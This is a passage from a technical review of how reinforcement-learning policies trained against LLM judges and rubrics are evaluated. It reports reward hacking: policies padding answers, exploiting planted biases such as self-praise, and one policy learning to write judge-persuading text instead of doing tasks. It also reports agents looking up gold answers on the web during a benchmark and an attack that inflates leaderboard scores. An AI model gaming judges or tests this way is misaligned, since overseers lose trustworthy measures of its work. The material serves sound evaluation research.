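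These are correlations, and nobody in the study trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The term "rubric-free" also needs care, because the graders' prompt included its own standards. Graders were told to value conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower mark. A prompt that valued thoroughness might have produced a milder result. The experiment shows that the rubric and another reasonable standard give sharply different assessments of this policy, but determining which is closer to the truth would require ratings from doctors or patients.

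A better training judge reduced the drop in ratings. Without the rubric, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the last case, which was the closest to parity, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the "include" criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. The overall rating without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and graders without the rubric preferred the base model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. Yet this run's score rose from 0.21 to 0.32 on HealthBench's official measure, which used new prompts, physicians' criteria and a judge that had never supplied the reward. The weaker reversal isn't evidence that training on more balanced rubrics would work better,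 because the same policy wrote both sets of answers.

The reversal does not always occur. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families rated a system's answers from 1 to 10 without access to the training rubric. The gains from adding an expert-guided rubric to the reward remained positive on every measure and at all three rubric weights tested. Unlike the graders of the medical answers, these judges had a reference answer for comparison.

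### A held-out score that peaks and falls

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses to outside benchmarks. The policy trained on medical prompts answered HealthBench Hard, and the one trained on science prompts answered 368 questions from ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. None of the 368 questions appeared in the training data.

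In medicine, the training judge's score and the held-out score rose together at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. On ResearchQA, the held-out score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen by about 22 points at step 600. Meanwhile, the reward on the training prompts reached 98% in medicine and 95% in science.

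The size of the gap proves little, since Claude Sonnet may simply be a stricter judge than GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues rely on the shapes of the curves. A constant bias shifts a curve but can't bend it. A bias that grows as the policy changes can bend it, as in this invented case:

| Step | True quality | Judge that is always 8 points too strict | Judge that deducts points for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
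| 0 | 30 | 22 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| 200 | 40 | 32 | 40 − 5 = 35 |
| 400 | 40 | 32 | 40 − 12 = 28 |

True quality stops improving at step 200, and the consistently strict judge's scores correctly level off there. The scores from the judge that penalizes length lose their entire gain, because the answers kept getting longer. A held-out score that falls while the reward rises is therefore strong evidence that the responses changed, but weaker evidence that they got worse.

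Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and look for other evidence. When their judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient. At step 600 in medicine, it accepted 41.5% of criteria that Claude Sonnet rejected, while the reverse happened on 2.5%. In science the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. The late responses also consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but contain little else. A real decline is therefore by far the most likely explanation. The size of the fall on ResearchQA is less certain, because by then every response was hitting the length limit. Some of the 22-point drop may reflect answers that were cut off, which is a real defect but might have lowered the score less under a higher limit.

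### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Rubric Dropout, based on the observation that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. At each step, they randomly remove 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They use the same reduced rubric for all 16 responses to the prompt because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The judge already grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

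To see why it might work, take two responses that each lead their group by 10 points of weight. The first owes its lead to one criterion worth 10 points, the second to ten criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has an even chance of removal, both keep an average lead of 5. But the first response's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. In general, when the removal probability is $f$ and $\delta_k$ is a response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, the variance of the lead is

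$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Dropout thus adds the most noise to the reward for responses that depend on a single heavily weighted criterion, as responses that use a simple trick often do. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

With the 8-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout raised the average held-out score over steps 400–600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best score hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. Dropout reduced but did not prevent the decline on ResearchQA, where the held-out score fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes an answer good. A rival method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate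 the responses, also did worse than the plain rubric.

At step 600 in science, choosing by the training judge's score would have meant picking the worse policy. The training judge accepted 89.5% of criteria for the ordinary policy and 88.3% for the one with 50% dropout, while Claude Sonnet accepted 46.0% and 53.4%.

Yang and colleagues tested two dropout rates on three sizes of policy in medicine and science. Dropout did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. But all except one of these comparisons set a single run with dropout against a single run without it. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which they trained twice with 50% dropout. Its held-out averages were 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout, so one run gained 3 points and the other gained nothing. The medical gains at the other sizes are no more than 2 points, so they could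 easily be chance. The science gains are larger and consistently positive, so they are better evidence that the method works.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses the same two judges. It keeps the training judge's score as the reward but gives it less influence when a separate check doesn't support it. Claude Sonnet, whose scores were not used in training, gave the trained model 0.317 with this method and 0.271 with ordinary GRPO.

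### Planting the bias

Wang and colleagues planted the judge's bias themselves, in an environment called CHERRL, so they don't have to infer it, unlike the researchers in all of the experiments above. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, grades each response against the rubric. A second copy checks for a single feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately. The gap between the average total and the average rubric score is always half the share of responses that have the feature, so the researchers can observe the exploitation directly.

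Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time, in training on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The biases favoured particular words, phrases of blessing, a set format, and self-praise. In the six runs where the policy exploited the bias, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell, as Yang and colleagues saw with natural biases. Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the step at which both the gap between the two scores and the favoured feature's frequency among top-scoring responses pass set thresholds.

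| Planted bias | Training data | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Set format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in successful responses by the odds in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses. Features that already occur in good answers get reinforced along with them, and the policy exploits them early. Self-praise was initially more common in bad answers and took more than 450 steps to emerge, so an evaluator who compared the scores at step 300 would have found nothing wrong with either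 self-praise run. Six runs are too few to be sure that features found in good answers are exploited earlier.

Exploitation usually spread fast once it began. In every case except the format bias, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format was probably harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

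The damage varied by bias and dataset. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It reached 44.4 with the word bias and 43.2 with the blessing bias, so both runs improved on the starting score but lost most of the gain from clean training. Anyone who compared these two runs only with the untrained model would have judged them modest successes. With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1. On VerInstruct, all three biases that the policy exploited left it worse at following instructions than before training.

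Wang and colleagues also tested whether the onset can be detected without the hidden scores. They gave a language-model agent the training logs, including prompts, responses and total rewards, and had it look for shortcuts by comparing early and late responses. The best version of the agent found all six shortcuts, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six.

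CHERRL's ordinary score still comes from a language model. Two of its authors regraded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the model's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any natural bias in Qwen3.5-27B affects both the reward and the ordinary score, so CHERRL can reveal exploitation only of the bias its authors planted. The results also come mainly from one small policy.

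### When the reference is another model

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, who had graded about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The three panel judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B was as good a judge as the panel. There is therefore no reason to side with the panel when the two disagree, and some of the 15–28% exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's mistakes. The finding about GPT-4o-mini is better supported, because that judge agreed less with the experts and the HealthBench scores also peaked in the middle of the run. However, the experts graded responses from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained for hundreds of steps against a judge.

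Using several judges from different labs helps only with the errors they don't share. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say they didn't know, with judges from four labs. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. The judges were especially likely to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. After training with a reward based on the majority vote of five judges, two models declined to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about these capitals that they had answered correctly before training.

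Scores that rise with both judges can also mislead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the held-out judge. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the results followed the familiar pattern, with the training judge's score approaching the maximum while the held-out score fell. Rubrics written by the larger model made the judges agree more on ordinary responses but didn't prevent the fall.

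When the small judges had learned from the larger model's written reasoning, both scores rose together, in training and on the test prompts. But one of the policies had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that persuades judges to give high marks. Its answers also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Neither the tests described so far nor the Arena-Hard result revealed the problem, which Liu and colleagues discovered by reading the responses.

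## Trace every route from the test into training

The test can leak into training even if the judge was never used as the reward. Test questions, answers, rubrics and scores can reach the base model, the judge, the agent's stored notes, or the developers who decide which version to publish. Each route leaves different signs, so an evaluator has to check them all.

### Test questions in the training set

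Makers of rubric training sets often start from existing collections of questions, and the benchmark may come from the same collection. Yang and colleagues built their science training set of 29,418 prompts on ResearchQA and used ResearchQA's validation questions as their science test. Because 335 of the 703 validation questions were also in the training set, they reported results only for the other 368.

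If a policy scores ten points higher on questions it has trained on, an overlap of this size inflates its overall score by 4.8 points. The real effect was probably smaller. The full set of 703 showed the same trends as the clean 368, only slightly weaker. The test rubrics also shared no criteria with the training rubrics, even for the same question, so the policy had not trained on the criteria used to score the test.

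An exact text search finds copied questions but misses reworded ones. To catch those, an evaluator can convert every question into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings) and read the closest pairs. Scoring the overlapping and clean questions separately before dropping the overlapping ones shows how much the overlap affected the results.

The 368 questions left after removing duplicates are new, but they come from a collection that also supplied the training prompts, so they aren't independent of training. HealthBench Hard, the medical test in the same study, comes from a different source than the medical training set and shares no prompts with it, so it is a better test of whether the gains carry over.

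### Test answers in pre-training

The base model's pre-training text may already contain the test, including the answers. The best-known case began when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from Alibaba, improved greatly on the benchmark MATH-500 even with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) puts the gain at 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

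In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had memorised the benchmark, so they gave it the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

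The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, although the missing text usually contained information needed to solve them. It correctly answered only 2% of the truncated problems from LiveMathBench, which was new at the time. A general ability to guess how maths problems end would have helped on LiveMathBench too, so memorisation is a much better explanation.

The completion test needs a control because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025 exactly. An evaluator should therefore compare the model's completion rate with another model's, and its rate on the old benchmark with its rate on a newer one of the same kind. A low rate is weaker evidence against contamination than a high rate is for it, since the model may have learned from a paraphrase or translation and be unable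 to reproduce the original word for word.

#### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment on problems that could not have been in the pre-training text. Their generator, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. They ran the experiment once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems, each time training on 700 problems and keeping 300 for validation.

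The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given it little to learn from. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the correct reward was instead

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 150 earns 0.25.

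With this reward, the Qwen model improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at most, which faded as the problems got longer. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came mainly from memorised answers.

The original comparison also had a fault unrelated to memorisation. The untrained Qwen model did much worse when the question came in a chat format it had never been trained to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model getting used to this format, and its score rose to roughly what the untrained model achieved without the chat format. An evaluator should therefore give the untrained model the prompt format that suits it best, or the "before" score will be too low.

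#### How a random reward can retrieve an answer

The mechanism Wu and colleagues propose depends on GRPO's limit on how far a training update can move each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.50 must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. Random rewards push it up and down equally often, and the effects of the two limits roughly cancel. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so on balance the token becomes more probable. The tokens of a memorised answer are often very probable already, and random rewards would make them more so.

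This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* describes the view that the limits have too little effect to matter and that random rewards help models already strong at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly distinguishes memorisation from skill, and identifies logic puzzles on which the models were strong without any sign of having seen the test.

Later studies support the finding that the benchmark had leaked. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the larger Qwen2.5-32B, given 80% of each problem, answered 60% of MATH-500 correctly but only 3.3% of AIME 2025. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found the same pattern of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B. They also found that a Qwen2.5 model trained with incorrect rewards assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers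 during training but lower probability to the text as a whole, as one would expect if training strengthened the recall of answers and slightly damaged everything else. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons, they could increase or reduce the model's reliance on memorised answers.

#### Random rewards can help on new problems too

Memorisation is not the only explanation, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from early in the next stage, which uses more curated and task-focused text. They trained both on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 or 13.7 points, depending on which checkpoint had written the responses, and the earlier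 one gained 0.6 or 2.9.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. There was nothing to solve in either case, so the instruction must have been enough to prompt a way of answering that training could strengthen.

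These results conflict less with those of Wu and colleagues than they seem to. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards gave no reliable improvement on clean problems, while Mao and colleagues found modest average gains with enormous variation between runs. The two studies also used different models and problems. Both sets of results suggest a higher score after training does not necessarily mean that the reward taught the policy what a good answer is.

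If a benchmark was written after the base model's release, memorisation can't explain a rubric-trained policy's improvement on it, but the explanation that Mao and colleagues found still could. A control run can address both. The developer trains a second policy in the same way but shuffles the judge's 16 scores among the 16 responses to each prompt, so the scores no longer indicate which response was better. The first policy's improvement over this control is the part of its gain that depends on the judge's verdicts. One control run is not enough if the results vary as widely as they did for Mao and colleagues.

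An evaluator can also adapt the partial-prompt test to rubric benchmarks by giving the base model half of a test conversation, or the first few criteria of its rubric, and checking whether it continues the text word for word. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model did well when it could see the rubric, so memorised criteria could raise a model's score a great deal.

### Answers found on the web during the test

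An agent with web access can look up the answers while it takes the test. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) checked for this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take extensive web searching to answer. They searched each attempt's records for visits or queries aimed at known benchmark sites, then had a language model judge whether the retrieved text closely matched the test question. They counted an attempt as leaked only if both checks flagged it.

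In one attempt, the agent found a dataset entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, and noted that it "might contain the answer directly". The entry did contain the answer, labeled "gold answer". Other agents found logs from earlier evaluations that showed previous agents' answers and whether they were correct. Publishing full records of agents' attempts is otherwise good practice, but it can spoil the benchmark for everyone who tests later.

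Pang and colleagues then blocked these sources and compared the results.

| Agent | Leaked attempts | Accuracy on these, unblocked | Accuracy on these, blocked | Overall, unblocked | Overall, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
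| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

The overall loss is roughly the share of leaked attempts times the accuracy lost on them. For Agents-A1, that is 11.2% of 45.1 points, or about 5 points. The other losses are smaller, but a few points can decide a ranking. With the sources blocked, Pang and colleagues' own 9-billion-parameter agent scores 61.6%, below Agents-A1's unblocked score but above its blocked one. They don't report how often it would have found leaked answers without the safeguards.

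Marking every leaked attempt as wrong would overcorrect, because the agents still answered between 46.5% and 76.2% of these questions correctly with the sources blocked. In one case Pang and colleagues describe, the agent had already worked out the answer from independent sources before it searched for the benchmark. Rerunning the test with the sources blocked gives a fairer estimate, though a block can also remove pages that an agent might legitimately have used.

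The safeguards block known hosting sites such as Hugging Face dataset pages and GitHub repositories, along with any address, query or search result that contains a benchmark's name. They also restrict access to local files. A blocklist can't cover copies on unlisted sites, and the audit would probably miss them too, so the leakage rates are best read as minimums. For tasks that don't need the live web, turning off web access or providing a fixed collection of pages is safer.

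Blocking the web doesn't remove what a model already knows. With no web or file access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions, while open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to broad knowledge acquired in training. The experiment doesn't show whether the model knew the facts or remembered the benchmark, but either way it has less searching to do than the benchmark was designed to require.

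The same precautions matter for rubric benchmarks. If the rubrics are public, an agent that finds one has the exact criteria the judge will use. A held-out judge won't detect this, because the response does meet those criteria.

### The judge's own training

A judge may itself have learned from the test. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a 9-billion-parameter judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They identify three places where test information could have entered the judge: its training data, the search for good prompts, and the formula that turns its ratings into a score.

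For training, Wan and colleagues used 10,905 tasks that larger models had graded, none with the same goal as a task in the test benchmarks. A coding agent repeatedly read the judge's failures and revised the judge's prompts. This kind of automated search can easily overfit to whatever it is scored on, so they kept benchmark labels out of it and scored it against about 20 trajectories (complete records of an agent's attempts) that a person had labelled and about 1,000 progress descriptions that another model had written.

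The third route was not fully closed. The judge rates each trajectory on seven dimensions, such as progress towards completion and the reliability of the evidence, and a small statistical model combines the ratings into one score. Wan and colleagues fitted both this model and the threshold for success to the correct labels from the same three benchmarks they reported results on. They then refitted the model in other ways to see how much this mattered.

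| Labels used to fit the scoring formula | AgentRewardBench | CUAStepBench | OmniGUIRewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three benchmarks, as reported | 76.6 | 74.2 | 85.1 |
| All three, but never the trajectory being scored | 75.9 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| Other benchmarks only, lowest result | 75.7 | 70.1 | 83.8 |

The figures are F1 scores, which combine how many successes the judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Excluding only the trajectory being scored changes little and even helps on CUAStepBench, so the formula wasn't memorising individual cases, which is plausible because its only input is seven numbers per trajectory. The bottom row is the closest estimate of how the judge would do on a new benchmark. In that row, SeekJudge loses its 1.3-point lead over a rival judge, CUAJudge, on OmniGUIRewardBench, and the two tie at 83.8.

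Wan and colleagues trained policies with SeekJudge as the reward and used the rule-based scoring of OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, as the held-out measure. For the reward, they used a second scoring formula, which they had fitted to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy, labelled by OSWorld's rules. The rules that graded the final policies had therefore helped to shape their reward. In one setting, they repeated the training with the first formula, which had not used these labels. The resulting policy succeeded on 36.5% of the test tasks, compared with 38.8% for the policy trained with the second formula and 30.4% for one trained directly on the rules. Repeated runs in this study typically differ by about 2 points, so the 2.3-point difference between the formulas could be chance. The advantage over training on the rules remained without the labels, at least in this setting.

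The shared labels also complicate a comparison of reward hacking. During training with CUAJudge, the policies' pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge but only 5.1 points according to the rules. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. SeekJudge seems much harder to exploit, but its scoring formula was trained to predict the rules' verdicts, so some of its agreement with them comes from that training.

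A judge can also influence the answer key. When Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, they used OpenAI's agent Codex to look for suspicious human labels. It flagged 51. Two annotators reviewed them, corrected 12 and discarded 7 cases they couldn't settle. The same Codex configuration was then tested as a judge and scored 77.9, the highest of any model. The corrections may all be right, but the review could fix only errors that Codex had flagged. Wrong labels that matched Codex's judgments stayed in the key and count in its favour.

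Evaluators who use someone else's judge should ask what it was trained on, which examples guided the choice of its prompt, and whose labels set its threshold. A judge that passes these checks can still share errors with the training judge if the two models are closely related.

### Advice drawn from the test tasks

Some agents improve by keeping written notes from earlier tasks and consulting them on later ones, with no change to their weights. Notes that draw on a test task can reveal its solution to the agent during the test. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in agents that build predictive models for competitions on the website Kaggle. Winners often publish their methods there, and many agents search the web for these methods or consult collections of past solutions.

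Even after the test competitions are removed by name, their solutions can reach training through related competitions. In the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a Kaggle competition series, one of the top solutions in the second round reused code from the winner of the first. If the first round is the test, advice drawn from the second can still contain the winning method. According to Jin and colleagues, concerns of this kind were one reason the leaderboard of MLE-bench, a widely used benchmark of Kaggle competitions, stopped accepting new entries.

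MLE-InsightBench has 12 test competitions and 148 others that can serve as sources of advice. A competition qualifies as a source only if no test competition could have influenced it, either as an earlier edition of the same series or through reused solutions. Earlier editions of a test competition are allowed, since a person entering the competition could have studied them too. A source may be more recent than a test competition if the two have no known connection, so the benchmark keeps more sources than it would with a strict date cutoff. But someone has to trace the connections, and a technique that became popular through a test competition could appear in a later one without credit. A date cutoff would exclude that later competition automatically.

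Jin and colleagues add more barriers. The agent that writes the advice has no access to files from the test competitions, and a list of 1,985 address patterns stops it from following links to them. It must also record the passages that support each piece of advice. The agent that takes the test has no web search and never sees the labels that determine its final score.

With the advice, the average score rose from 0.302 to 0.676, on a scale set by the worst and best results on each task. On one task, forecasting the electricity use and production of Estonian households with solar panels, the average error fell from 228 to 65, although none of the related source competitions was about energy. In one run without advice, the agent built its forecasts on data that would arrive two days too late to be used. Its validation data included those figures, so it estimated an error of 29, but its error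 on the real test was 234. The advice included a general warning to use only data available at the time of the forecast, which is useful knowledge from other tasks and doesn't depend on the answer to this one.

The barriers can't remove what the language models learned in pre-training. Several of the test competitions took place in 2025, and the pre-training data for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which wrote the advice, may include their winning solutions. Requiring a cited source for each piece of advice reduces this risk, but the model's memory could still affect which passages it treats as important.

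Stored notes can also turn a held-out judge into a training judge. Suppose an agent sees the held-out judge's verdict after each test task, writes down what the judge marked down, and reads those notes before the next task. By the end of the test, the agent has adapted to the judge even though its weights haven't changed. To prevent this, an evaluator can withhold the verdicts until the test ends and reset the agent's notes after each task. If the test is meant to measure learning from one task to the next, the evaluator should use one judge for feedback and a different one for the scores that count.

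### Choosing a version by its test score

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score inflates that score. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on a separate set of 100 pass/fail tasks. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the chosen checkpoint will score about 57.7% on average. If the untrained model also has a true success rate of 50% and the developer tests it once, the reported gain will average about 7.7 points, although the true gain is zero.

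In practice all ten checkpoints usually take the same 100 tasks, which reduces the problem. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score and doesn't help any one checkpoint to win. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the winner's average advantage is

$$7.7 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the advantage is about 3.8 points. More tasks also reduce it. With 1,000 separate tasks per checkpoint, it would be about 2.4 points.

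The same thing happens when a developer uses test results to choose the learning rate, the judge's prompt or the base model, as Mehta and colleagues did with one of their five outside benchmarks. The cleanest remedy is to make these choices with one set of tasks and report results on another that wasn't used for any decision. Otherwise the developer can decide in advance which result to report, such as the last checkpoint's score or an average over a set period. Wan and colleagues averaged five evaluations evenly spaced over each run, and Yang and colleagues averaged the held-out scores from steps 400 to 600.

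Reporting the best checkpoint instead of the average can change the conclusion. When Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with the rival method that reweights criteria, the best checkpoints were almost equal, at 31.2% and 31.0%, but the averages were 28.2% and 27.0%. A developer could also obtain the best-checkpoint result only by consulting the held-out judge throughout training.

Picking the best of several training runs can mislead even when every score is accurate. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, a model that started at 13.5% reached 80% in the best of 16 runs with random rewards, but the average across runs was 18%. The best run probably did produce a much better model, but someone training once with the same method should expect a score nearer the average.

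Selection can even happen within a single test, when an agent gets several attempts at a task. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks on any attempt, runs out of time on 20% and gives a wrong answer on the rest. Pang and colleagues calculate that it will solve 50% if it may start again up to five times, but only after running out of time. If it could start again after every failure, it would solve 95%, because the decision to stop would depend on the answer key. Pang and colleagues allowed restarts only when time ran out, so their agent did not benefit from the key. Restarts still raised its BrowseComp score from 54.5% to 61.6%, so comparing the higher score with another agent's single-attempt score would be unfair.

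#### What theory predicts about reused tests

The ten checkpoints in the example existed before anyone saw a score. Reusing the test is more dangerous when each new version depends on earlier scores. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) analyses this problem. With $n$ test examples and $k$ versions, the largest error in the scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ if the versions are fixed in advance, but it can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each version can depend on earlier results.

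*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that raises a test score without access to the correct answers. The attacker submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees only each sheet's total score. The best sheet will score about 54%. The attacker then reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, so that each sheet is slightly better than chance on this test, and answers each question by majority vote of the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60%, although it contains no knowledge of the subject and would score 50% on new questions.

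Both papers propose ways to reveal less about the test. Dwork and colleagues' method compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise, it reports the test score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 points, the attacker in the example would usually learn no more than one or two of the 100 scores. An evaluator can apply the same idea to a held-out judge by telling the developers only whether a new version is clearly better than the last.

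Reusing a test set has done less harm in practice than theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions in which entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one test set, while a second set decided the final ranking. It found little sign of substantial overfitting to the set that entrants could check. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested models on new versions of two well-known image classification test sets. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test, but the models that had scored highest on the old test generally scored highest on the new one too. If years of selecting models by test score had caused the drop, the ranking would probably have changed more, so the more likely cause is that the new images were somewhat harder.

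This is reassuring for a developer who compares a few dozen checkpoints with a held-out judge, but not for one who puts that judge in the reward. The researchers in those studies received one overall score per model and mostly tried changes they had other reasons to think useful. A policy in training receives a score for every response, and the algorithm changes the policy directly to increase that score. An automated search that reads individual verdicts and rewrites a prompt in response, like the one behind SeekJudge, falls somewhere between the two.

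The theory of reused tests also deals with a different kind of error. It covers chance errors, such as those from a set of tasks that happens to suit one model, and a larger test reduces them. Reinforcement learning exploits the judge's consistent mistakes, which a larger test doesn't reduce because the judge makes them at the same rate on 10,000 tasks as on 100.

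## Choose a judge and a measure that do not share the training judge's errors

A held-out judge can be free of every kind of leakage and still accept the same bad answers as the training judge. How likely this is depends on how much the evaluator differs from the one used in training. The table lists changes to the evaluator from smallest to largest.

| What the evaluator uses | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
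| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another judge from the same family | Careless errors of one model | Tastes and blind spots that the family shares | Judge fees |
| A judge from another family | Tastes peculiar to the training judge's family | Errors common to most language models, and gaps in the rubric | Judge fees |
| Another rubric | Gaps peculiar to the training rubric | Faults that neither rubric mentions | Expert time to write it |
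| No rubric | Padding and other faults that no criterion covers | Faults that suit the judge's own taste | Judge fees |
| A program that checks the outcome | Failure at the task, however persuasive the answer | Everything the program can't test | Work to build it, then almost nothing per answer |
| Human experts | Errors that all language models share | Rare faults, and faults that experts overlook | Hours of skilled work |

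These options can be combined for a harder test, but changing one thing at a time helps to find the cause of a gap.

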